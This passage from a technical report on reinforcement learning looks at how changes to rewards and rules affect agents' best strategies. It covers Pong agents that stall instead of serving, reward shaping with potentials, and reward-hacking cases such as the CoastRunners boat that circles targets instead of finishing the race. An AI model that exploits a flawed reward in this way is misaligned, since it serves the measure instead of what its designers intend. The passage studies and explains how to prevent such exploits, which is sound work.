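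The training runs that the strategies come from also matter. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that independent learners can overfit to the partners they trained with and do worse with new ones, especially when they see little of their surroundings. A strategy's measured payoff may therefore depend on how familiar its partner is, as well as on how good the strategy is.

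The most serious limitation is that the table contains only strategies somebody thought to include. Researchers measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by its regret, which is the most any player could gain by switching alone. Suppose a table for rock-paper-scissors includes only rock and paper, with 1 for a win and 0 for a draw. Paper is then dominant, and the regret is zero when both players choose it. In the full game the regret is 1, because a player who switched to scissors would win every round, but this can't be seen from the small table because it omits scissors.

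Lanctot and colleagues add strategies to the table in rounds. In each round, they find a mixture of the current strategies, such as an equilibrium of the table, train a new strategy against it, and add that strategy to the table. The opponents stay fixed while the new strategy trains, so the usual single-agent methods apply. In a finite two-player game, the process is certain to reach an equilibrium of the full game if each new strategy is an exact best reply to an equilibrium of the current table, though it may have to add every strategy first. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, so an improvement may exist even when training fails to find one.

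Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) show in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* how the process can waste a round. In their version of rock-paper-scissors with imperfectly trained strategies, one player, following the table, mixes rock and paper evenly and never uses scissors. The best reply to that mixture is paper, but adding paper still doesn't let the other player form the equilibrium's even mix. In their experiments, they measured regret against the strategies each run had found and against a separate set from other runs. The separate set can reveal a weakness that the run's own table misses, but it gives only a lower bound on the true regret, since there may be a better reply that no run has found.

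## Changing the reward while the rules stay fixed

A designer can test how a reward function affects behavior by changing one number in it, keeping the rules fixed, and retraining the agents. This works even when the game is too large to solve on paper. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) did this with Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. When the number was at one end of its range, the agents tried to score. At the other end, they kept the ball in play for hundreds of hits, and somewhere in between they stopped serving.

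### One number in Pong

A separate deep Q-network controlled each paddle. Each was a neural network that estimated the Q-value of each action from the screen image, because Pong has far too many possible screens for a table of estimates. The two networks were independent learners. Both received the whole screen as input, and each could move up, move down, stand still or press fire, the button that launches the ball.

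Tampuu and colleagues trained agents to play Pong with nine values of $\rho$, the reward for scoring, from 1 to −1. The player who missed the ball always received −1. Ordinary Pong has $\rho=1$, which makes it zero-sum. At $\rho=-1$, both players received −1 whenever the ball went out.

The reward for a point splits into two parts. Both players lose $(1-\rho)/2$ because the rally has ended, and a further $(1+\rho)/2$ passes from the player who missed to the player who scored. At $\rho=0.5$, for example, each player loses 0.25 and then 0.75 passes between them, so the scorer ends with 0.5 and the player who missed ends with −1. Lowering $\rho$ increases the players' combined loss when a rally ends and reduces the difference between winning and losing it.

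Training lasted 12.5 million time steps at each value. The agents then played ten test games, each lasting until one side had 21 points, with these averages:

| Reward for scoring, $\rho$ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
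| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents hit the ball about seven times per point and often bounced it off the walls at an angle, which makes it harder to return. The cooperative agents almost never bounced it off the walls. In their longest rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the court and hit the ball straight across. The edge helps because a random move there can shift a paddle in only one direction, and the agent corrects it on the next step.

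Rally length and wall bounces change unevenly between the two extremes. Rallies stay at around seven hits until $\rho=0.5$, get shorter at 0.25 and 0, and are still only 6.2 hits long at −0.5. They then jump to about 410 hits. Wall bounces fall at first, rise to their highest value at 0.25, and then fall almost to zero.

The jump makes sense given what each agent can gain on its own. For any $\rho$ between −1 and 0, every point gives both players a negative reward, so the best result for both is a rally that never ends. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study, point out that agents benefit from trying to prolong the rally only if they are good enough to keep the ball in play. If one of them will soon miss anyway, an agent does better to compete for the smaller penalty, such as −0.5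 instead of −1. This resembles the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply only to a partner who cooperates. A small change in $\rho$ could then switch a pair of learners from short rallies to endless ones.

Nobody has a comparable explanation for the peak in wall bounces at 0.25, which may be due to chance. The ten test games differ only in their random seeds, so their spread shows how much the play of already trained agents varied, not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Another pair trained at 0.25 might have used the walls less. Even within the ten games, the spread for the cooperative agents was large, at 543 hits around the average of 655.

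Differences in the strength of the training signal might also explain the uneven results at intermediate values of $\rho$. In ordinary Pong, both players get a reward of size 1 after every point, but at $\rho=0$ only the player who loses the point gets a nonzero reward. For the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum at every $\rho$. The agents still avoided serving when $\rho$ was 0 or below, so a weak signal doesn't explain why they avoided it.

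### Why the agents stopped serving

After each point, play resumes only when the player who scored presses fire, and nothing forces it to do so. The average wait was 114 frames at $\rho=1$ and grew as $\rho$ fell, levelling off at around 400 frames.

That is how long the wait lasts if the agent never chooses to serve. In the test games the agents acted at random on one step in a hundred, and one random action in four is fire, so an accidental serve comes once every 400 frames on average. This suggests that agents with $\rho$ at 0 or below never chose to serve. The wait of 592 frames at −0.75 is only weak evidence of a further effect, because games at that setting varied by about 300 frames. During most of training the agents explored five times as often, so accidental serves came about every 80 frames, and even agents that never chose to serve got plenty of practice at rallying.

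A simple model, which is this report's own, shows when a serve is worth making. It looks only at the next point. Suppose that the server wins the point with probability $p$. Serving is then worth

$$p\rho-(1-p)=p(1+\rho)-1$$

while refusing to serve is worth 0. Serving pays only if

$$p>\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

To gain reward on average by serving, the server needs a chance of winning the point above 0.5 at $\rho=1$, 0.57 at 0.75, 0.67 at 0.5, and 0.8 at 0.25. At $\rho=0$, a server certain to win would only break even, and at any negative $\rho$, serving always loses reward. Discounting doesn't change these thresholds as long as won and lost points take equally long, since it shrinks both rewards by the same factor.

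The measured waits before serving get longer as the threshold rises. At $\rho=0$, where the model rules out choosing to serve, they are as long as would be expected from accidental serving alone. The model fits less well above 0. Two equally good players each win half their points, so the average reward from serving is zero at $\rho=1$ and negative at every lower value. Yet the agents chose to serve at least some of the time at $\rho=0.75$, 0.5 and 0.25.

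Tampuu and colleagues suggest that the agents served when the opponent happened to be badly placed. Their chance of winning would then be well above a half, and moments good enough to justify a serve would become rarer as the threshold rose, which fits the lengthening waits. But the networks also overestimated their future rewards. At $\rho=1$, both players in a match predicted about 0.5 in most situations, when the realistic figure for two equal players is about 0. Q-learning is known for this bias because it updates towards the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. An agent that overestimates its reward from playing may serve when it should wait, although a bias that raised the estimates for serving and waiting equally wouldn't affect the choice. The published measurements aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

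Stalling depended on a rule as well as the reward. If the machine had launched the ball automatically, no strategy could have delayed the next point, so none of the nine rewards could have produced stalling. At $\rho=0$ the agents would have had to play, and each would have had a reason to try to score, since scoring at least avoids conceding.

### When the best reward differs from the designer's aim

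In the cooperative version of Pong, the researchers wanted the agents to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. If agents are penalized for every lost ball, they can also avoid the penalty by keeping the ball out of play. A reward for every frame with the ball in play would match the aim better. However, even a reward that matches the aim exactly may not be the best one for an agent with limited time or memory to learn from.

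Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a formal problem, now called the optimal reward problem. It uses two functions where reinforcement learning normally has one. The designer judges the agent by a score $F$, which they call fitness because they had evolution in mind. The agent never learns from $F$ directly. It learns from a reward function $r$, which the designer chooses from a set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$. The best choice for a learner $A$ is

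$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from a range $P$ of environments the agent might face, and $h$ is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime there, so the score counts early mistakes as well as final skill. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the same choice in engineering terms, where a designer has an objective for judging behaviour and must decide which reward to build into the agent.

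If the candidate rewards include a copy of the designer's score, the best candidate is, by definition, at least as good as that copy. Whether it is better, and by how much, depends on the learner and the environment.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put a Q-learning agent in a six-by-six gridworld, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. These corners differed between environments but stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step, and the designer's score rose by 1 for each step without hunger. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

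The researchers then tried 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. An agent spends most of its life hungry, so the difference between the first two numbers matters most, and it amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst.

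This reward beat every reward that depended only on eating, even though the designer cared only about eating. Every reward function that did so penalised thirst. With a reward for eating alone, the agent has to drink, cross the grid, and eat before it has any evidence that drinking was useful, and bootstrapping carries that value back only one square at a time. The thirst penalty makes drinking look worthwhile at once, but it has to be about the right size. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

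Among the rewards based only on eating, one that gave zero for every hungry step did much worse than one that gave a small negative value. Singh and colleagues think the negative value made the agent explore more. The agent's estimates of how good each action is start near zero, so if being hungry is penalized, actions it has tried soon look worse than actions it hasn't, and it tries the new ones.

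In a second experiment, the agent was limited by memory instead of time. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. Whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and it planned using a model that ignored where it had already looked. When its reward was 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, it usually got stuck, and ate 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward the researchers found gave much more weight to actions the agent hadn't recently taken from its current square than to eating. With that reward, the same agent ate about 409 because it kept searching the corridors in turn.

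These rewards are good only for particular learners in particular environments. If thirst didn't prevent eating, a penalty for thirst would just draw the agent away from the food. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with enough time, a suitable learning method and a full view of its situation could do as well as possible by learning directly from the designer's score.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since the designer has to simulate an agent's whole lifetime many times to judge each candidate reward. The designer could use those simulations to search for a good strategy directly, but in these experiments the reward carries over to new environments better than a strategy does. A fixed route from water to food is useless when they are in different corners, but an agent that gets less reward when it is thirsty can learn the new route.

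### Payments between agents, and rewards that change during training

A designer may also want to change the reward when one agent's choices harm another. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a Q-learner is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly. The fast route causes pollution, which builds up over time and lowers the combined reward of the learner and a second party, the principal. Without payments, the learner nearly always took the fast route. With a simple subsidy, it chose the detour more often early in each episode, and the combined reward rose. Because one side pays what the other receives, the subsidy itself adds nothing to that total, so the gain came entirely from the change in behaviour.

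Some researchers instead have the learners pay each other. The difficulty is choosing the size of the payments, especially if the rewards of the game change during training. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, study this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. One existing method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed size $x$, which count as reward. In Altmann and colleagues' analysis, two cooperators each gain $2x$, a lone cooperator gains $x$, and a lone defector loses $x$. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does, if

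$$x\geq\max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

With these payoffs, a token of 1 is just large enough that defecting never earns more than cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns −1. Against a defector, both earn −2. If the game's own rewards are multiplied by ten and the token stays at 1, defecting becomes dominant again. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns −8 and defecting earns −1. Against a defector, cooperating earns −29 and defecting earns −20. In a game without tokens, multiplying every payoff by ten would not change which action is dominant.

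Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, calculates how much reward to transfer between agents from the rewards themselves. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which the training program uses to adjust both agents' rewards. Suppose one agent keeps exploiting the other. It reports 0, the victim's average is −3, and the difference is −3. The exploiter's reward falls to −3 and the victim's rises to 0, so T and S have changed places. Cooperating now earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (−1 versus −3) and a defector (0 versus −2), which makes it dominant. The same holds if the designer multiplies all the payoffs by a positive number or adds a constant, because their order stays the same.

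The researchers tested this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in three gridworld games with two to twelve agents, running each method 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the gridworlds. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink towards zero, rise in steps from ten times their normal size, or swing up and down. DRIVE kept up cooperation, apart from brief dips when the swinging rewards came close to zero and left almost nothing to compare. MATE held up in only one game, under one of these schedules. LIO, a third method in which agents learn how much reward to give each other, coped with every schedule in one of the four games but did much worse in the others.

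MATE's failure with shrinking rewards is harder to explain than its failure with growing ones. By the inequality above, a token of 1 should have been more than large enough, but cooperation still fell. So the payoff analysis identifies one way fixed payments can fail, but there must be at least one other way that appears only in training.

DRIVE's proofs assume that any change in the rewards affects all agents equally. The method also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false differences and have others penalised unfairly. Agents couldn't lie in the experiments because the reports were part of the training program, not actions they chose. Their strategies didn't take the reports as input either, so by the working test given earlier, DRIVE changes only the reward.

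Payments can also be part of the rules. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained two independent Q-learners that took turns choosing whether to help each other. Helping reduced the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other agent's by 100. After 5,000 episodes of 20 steps, neither agent helped, and both had a return of 0. The researchers then gave each agent one unit of money, which it could offer for help on the other's turn. The other agent had to accept the money and help. Both agents paid at every opportunity, helped all ten times, and ended with a return of 990.

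Both versions used the same reward function, since money had no value in itself. They differed in what the agents could do and observe, and in whether a helper could refuse. The jump from 0 to 990 is less surprising than it looks, because an agent that pays gets 100 and loses no reward by giving up the money. The arrangement also relies on strict turn-taking, which returns the money to each agent just before it needs to pay again. An agent that needed help twice in a row would have no money to pay the second time.

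## Which reward changes leave the best strategy unchanged

Designers often adjust rewards without meaning to change what the agent should do. They scale down large rewards to suit a neural network, subtract a small amount at every step to discourage delay, or add extra rewards that guide the agent toward a distant goal. Some of these adjustments never change the best strategy, while others leave it unchanged under one set of rules but change it under another.

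### Multiplying every reward

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number multiplies the expected return of every strategy by that number, so the best strategy stays the best. This holds under any rules. In a game with several players, each player can have a different multiplier, because a player finds its best reply by comparing only its own returns. The multiplier must be positive because zero would make all strategies equally good, and a negative number would make the worst strategy the best.

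The multiplication also has to cover everything the agent counts as reward, including payments between agents such as the MATE tokens described earlier.

A learner may still behave differently after a reward change that leaves the best strategy the same. The Q-learner with a temperature, described earlier, eventually cooperates 27 per cent of the time in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma at a temperature of 1. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten and the temperature stays at 1, the learner cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds. Defecting is the best reply in both cases, but the learner explores less in the second because the gap between its value estimates for cooperating and defecting is larger.

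### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose the designer adds a constant $k$ to the reward at every step. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the return changes by

$$k\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})$$

Adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step increases an episode's return by the discounted sum of $k$ over its $n$ steps. If every episode has the same length, this sum is the same for every strategy, so the best strategy doesn't change. The same is true if play never ends, in which case the sum is $k/(1-\gamma)$. But if the agent can end the episode, its strategy affects $n$, and the constant gives it a reason to stay if $k$ is positive or to leave early if $k$ is negative.

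For example, suppose an agent stands in a corridor with three exits, and the game ends when it takes one. A pit one step away gives a reward of −5, a near door two steps away gives 3, and a far door eight steps away gives 8. Rewards are not discounted. The designer then adds a penalty for every step.

| Penalty per step | Pit | Near door | Far door | Best exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 3 | 8 | Far door |
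| 1 | −6 | 1 | 0 | Near door |
| 10 | −15 | −17 | −72 | Pit |

The best exit changes from the far door to the near door once the penalty exceeds 5/6, and from the near door to the pit once it exceeds 8. A reward for every step instead favors staying longer. With no time limit and no discounting, even a tiny reward per step makes it best never to leave.

Suppose only the rules change, so that every episode lasts 20 steps and an agent that has gone through an exit waits outside, still receiving the penalty at each step. A penalty of 10 then lowers every strategy's total by 200 points, and the far door remains the best exit at any penalty. Under the original rules, the agent could reduce its total penalty by leaving sooner. Similarly, the agents in Pong could reduce theirs by stalling, because they could control how often a point ended.

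### Hints that cancel out

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before finding it. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the best strategy. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its reward changes by

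$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back loses it again.

Klassen (2016) describes one of the test cases from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* in lecture slides on the paper. An agent crosses a square grid to the opposite corner and loses 1 point per step. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Since each attempt makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With no discounting, the change in potential is added to the reward for each step, so a step towards the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. The agent gets useful feedback immediately instead of having to reach the far corner first.

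The proof that such hints are harmless only requires adding up the rewards. Let $r_t$ be the original reward at step $t$, and suppose that play lasts $n$ steps. The return with shaping is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain in the total. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent passes through states with potentials 2, 5 and 4 before play ends at potential 0. The three steps add 2.5, −1.4 and −4 to the reward. After discounting, these sum to 2.5 − 1.26 − 3.24 = −2, which is minus the potential of the first state.

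The agent can't affect the potential of the first state, because the rules set that state before it acts. If the potential is also zero wherever play ends, every strategy's expected return changes by the same amount. In endless play, the last term shrinks to zero if the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The strategies therefore keep the same ranking and the same gaps in expected return. As Klassen notes, nearly optimal strategies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because learners often stop slightly short of the best one.

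The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to know where the agent's moves lead. It does require the right potentials in the states where play ends. In the corridor without a step penalty, suppose the near door has a potential of 6 and every other state has 0. Leaving by the near door then earns 3 + 6 = 9, since no later step subtracts the 6, and this beats the 8 from the far door. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the potential must be zero in every terminal state, including the state in which a time limit cuts off a training episode.

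They also use potentials to explain when adding a constant is safe. Adding a constant $c$ at every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$, except at the end of play. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, that potential is 100. Each ordinary step adds 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, but the final step, into a terminal state with potential zero, adds −100. That is the same discounted total the agent would lose by taking the penalty forever, so it can't avoid the loss by leaving. An ordinary step penalty doesn't include this final −100, which is why agents can gain by leaving early.

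The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.99, but the designer leaves $\gamma$ out and uses the plain difference in potential as the shaping reward. Stepping from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 gives a reward of 10, and stepping back gives −10 one step later, which is discounted to −9.9. Each round trip gains 0.1, and going back and forth forever is worth about 5. With the correct term, the first step gives 9.9 and the second gives −10, which is discounted to −9.9, so the round trip gains nothing.

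Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive scaling, any reward change that isn't a difference of potentials may make a worse strategy optimal unless the designer assumes more about the rules. Such a change may still be safe in a particular game, but the designer has to check.

### The same best strategy, but different learning

If the potential $\Phi(s)$ equals the highest return the agent can expect from state $s$, the agent doesn't have to plan ahead, because the best action earns a shaped reward of zero on average and every worse action earns less. The designer would have to solve the game to know these values, but a rough estimate can still help.

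A learner's initial estimates also affect whether it benefits from the ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential with Q-learners on a 25-by-25 grid. Learners whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, but those that started at −1 or 1 hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, untried actions look better than the best action, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first mediocre action the agent tries can look better than everything else.

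Even a sensible potential can discourage a step in the right direction. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from a state with potential 100 to one with potential 101 changes the reward by 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. The proof guarantees that these changes, summed over a whole course of play, leave the best strategy the same, but the agent learns from individual steps and may avoid this one early in training.

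Advice about actions, such as "go right or down", is harder to add to the reward without changing the best strategy. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the same addition leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$ instead of $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent chooses $a_0$, so it can now affect the difference. The designer can correct for this by having the agent add the potential back when it compares actions. An earlier method was meant to avoid the problem by starting all the potentials at zero and learning them from the advice during training. In *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) showed by proof and experiment that this method can still change the best strategy. When they corrected it, good advice no longer made learning faster. Their own solution keeps the advice out of the reward and instead biases the agent's choice of action towards the advice,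 gradually reducing the bias to zero.

### Shaping in games with several learners

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to Nash equilibria in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other players' strategies are fixed, shaping changes a player's return by the same amount whatever that player does. The player's best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, even if only some players receive shaping.

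But shaping can change which of these equilibria the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners on a game in which the first agent starts by choosing between a safe state, which leads to a reward of 9, and a risky one. In the risky state, each agent picks one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Going to the safe state is an equilibrium, and so is going to the risky state and matching on either action. Mismatching isn't an equilibrium, because the first agent could get 9 by choosing the safe state instead.

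Without shaping, the agents reached the equilibria worth 10 in 72 per cent of cases. The researchers then gave potentials of 5 to the start, 10 to the risky state, 15 to the state the agents enter when they match, and 0 to every other state. With these potentials, the agents always learned to match. When the researchers gave the potential of 15 to the mismatched state instead, the agents always ended up with the safe option rather than matching.

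Both sets of potentials leave the payoffs in the same order. With either set, shaping subtracts 5 points, the potential of the starting state, from every path's total, so matching earns 5 overall, safety 4 and mismatching −15. But the bad potentials still interfere with learning. Entering the mismatched state brings an immediate bonus of 5, and the penalty comes only when the agents leave it. This bonus may have led them to mismatch so often that the first agent learned to avoid the risky state, leaving the pair few chances to practise matching.

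Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus that wasn't based on potentials. Agents received 10 points for entering the risky state and 30 for entering the mismatched state, and never had to give the points back. The route through the mismatched state now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for safety. The agents learned to mismatch, which earned the most in the new game but the least in the original.

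### Paying a player for its partner's choice

In a one-round game, a designer can also add a bonus that depends only on the other player's action without changing the best strategy. Suppose a player in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 extra points whenever its partner cooperates. Its payoffs become R = 8, S = 0, T = 9 and P = 1. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, because the player receives the same bonus whichever action it chooses.

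If the players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, the bonus does affect the best strategy. A partner who uses grim trigger will cooperate tomorrow only if the player cooperates today, so defecting now also means losing all the future bonuses. The threshold for cooperation derived earlier, $(T-R)/(T-P)$, falls from 1/3 to

$$\frac{9-8}{9-1}=\frac{1}{8}$$

At a discount factor of 0.2, defecting against this partner earns more than cooperating without the bonus. With the bonus, cooperating is worth 8/0.8 = 10 and defecting is worth 9 + 0.2 × 1/0.8 = 9.25, so cooperating becomes the better choice, even though the bonus never rewards the player for its own cooperation.

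A deduction has the opposite effect. If each player loses 2 points whenever its partner cooperates, then R = 1, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1. Defecting is still the best reply in a single round. But mutual cooperation now gives each player no more than mutual defection does, so grim trigger can't sustain cooperation at any discount factor below 1.

If the players repeat the game without memory, the bonus again leaves the best strategy unchanged. If they have memory, the designer can preserve the best strategy by offsetting the bonus with a later deduction, as in potential-based shaping. With a discount factor of 0.5, a bonus of 5 in one round would require a deduction of 10 in the next.

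### Rewards that open a loop

Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly are a common cause of trouble. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Behboudian and colleagues, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards while heading towards the goal and losing nothing while heading away.

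Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal at the end. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points to every forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. With no discounting, an agent that does this forever can collect far more than 100. Giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead fixes this, because a backward move then loses 4 and a round trip loses 2, as it did originally.

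In 2016, OpenAI described a similar case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, expecting it to race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than human players usually did.

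Robot soccer can have the same weakness. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a player rewarded for scoring, with an extra reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for a goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly documented. One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it look successful. This isn't clearly a loop, unlike the boat and bicycle examples, but here too the measure of success didn't match what the designer wanted.

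#### When looping beats finishing

A single rule can determine whether a loop is worth exploiting. Suppose a boat can finish a race in 50 steps, which gives a reward of 10 and ends play. It can instead circle near the start and hit a target that appears every ten steps, beginning with the tenth, for a reward of 1 each time. The finish is still 50 steps away after each lap. There is no time limit, and the discount factor is 0.99.

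Finishing at once is worth

$$10\times0.99^{50}\approx6.05$$

while circling forever is worth

$$0.99^{10}+0.99^{20}+0.99^{30}+\dots=\frac{0.99^{10}}{1-0.99^{10}}\approx9.46$$

The boat should therefore never finish. Finishing after a few laps is also worse than never finishing, because its value always lies between 6.05 and 9.46.

Now suppose that the target appears only every 20 steps, beginning with the twentieth, and all the rewards stay the same. Circling forever is then worth

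$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{1-0.99^{20}}\approx4.49$$

and the boat should finish at once. The best strategy changes when the interval goes from 15 steps, where circling is worth 6.15, to 16, where it is worth 5.73.

The longer interval makes finishing better than looping only when the discount factor is between about 0.936 and 0.993. At 0.999, circling with 20-step laps is worth about 49, compared with 9.5 for finishing, because the agent gives more weight to rewards far in the future. At 0.9, circling is also better, because the prize is so distant that it is worth only 0.05, while the rewards from the targets, which start sooner, are worth 0.14.

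#### Repairing the reward or the rules

With the original ten-step laps, the designer could fix the reward function by raising the finishing prize above 15.6 or cutting the reward for a target below 0.64. Both fixes depend on the rules staying the same. If a later version let the target reappear every five steps, circling would be worth 19.4 and the finishing prize would have to exceed 32.

Adding a potential-based bonus for progress towards the finish wouldn't stop the boat from circling, because circling is already the best strategy and this kind of bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged. If the targets were only meant to guide the boat, the designer should replace the reward for hitting them with a potential-based reward for progress. The boat would then gain nothing by repeating the same stretch of the course. If hitting targets is part of the aim, the designer has to decide how many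 hits would make up for not finishing.

The designer could instead change the rules so that the target never comes back. This limits what the boat can earn from the target, whatever the discount factor. The boat would still make one detour, since hitting the target after ten steps and then finishing is worth 6.38, slightly more than finishing at once.

A time limit also gets the boat to the finish, but it may not stop the looping. With a limit of 100 steps and a visible clock, the best strategy is to do five laps and then finish just in time. This is worth 7.40, compared with 6.05 for finishing at once and 6.00 for circling until time runs out. A designer who checked only whether the boat finished might think the limit had solved the problem.

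Changing the rules is the more reliable fix when it removes the repeated reward altogether, but it isn't always possible. Someone training an agent for an existing game or a real bicycle can change the reward much more easily than how the game or the bicycle works. They have more freedom to change the rules during training, as the title of Randløv's later paper, *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (2000), suggests, but the agent must then also cope with the original physics.

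### Rewards that are equivalent only under particular rules

If the designer knows the rules exactly and they won't change, other reward changes besides scaling and shaping also leave the best strategy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues extend the result of Ng and colleagues in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal strategies in a given task.

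Changing the reward for something the agent shouldn't do anyway can leave the best strategy unchanged. In the corridor without a step penalty, raising the near door's reward from 3 to 7 makes no difference to the best strategy, because the far door still gives 8. But if the far door jams a quarter of the time, and an agent that finds it jammed gets nothing, the far door is worth only 6 on average. The agent should still choose the far door when the near door gives 3, but should take the near door when it gives 7.

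A designer can also move reward between the possible results of the same action while keeping the average the same. In the rover example from the start, a designer could replace both the 10 for arriving down the slope and the −10 for crashing with 0. With even odds, the slope's average value doesn't change, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the rover should take the detour either way. If the slope becomes safer and the rover arrives four times in five, the slope is better than the detour under the original reward function, but it is still worth 0 under the replacement, so the rover should keep taking the detour there.

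This also makes it harder to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the rover has even odds of crashing on the slope, its best strategy is to take the detour under either reward function, so an observer can't tell from its route which one it has. An observer who guessed wrong would still predict its behaviour correctly until the odds of a crash changed. Confusing a reward function with a scaled or potential-shaped version of itself wouldn't cause this mistake, because scaling and potential shaping leave the best strategy unchanged whatever the odds of a crash.

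## Changing the rules while the rewards stay fixed

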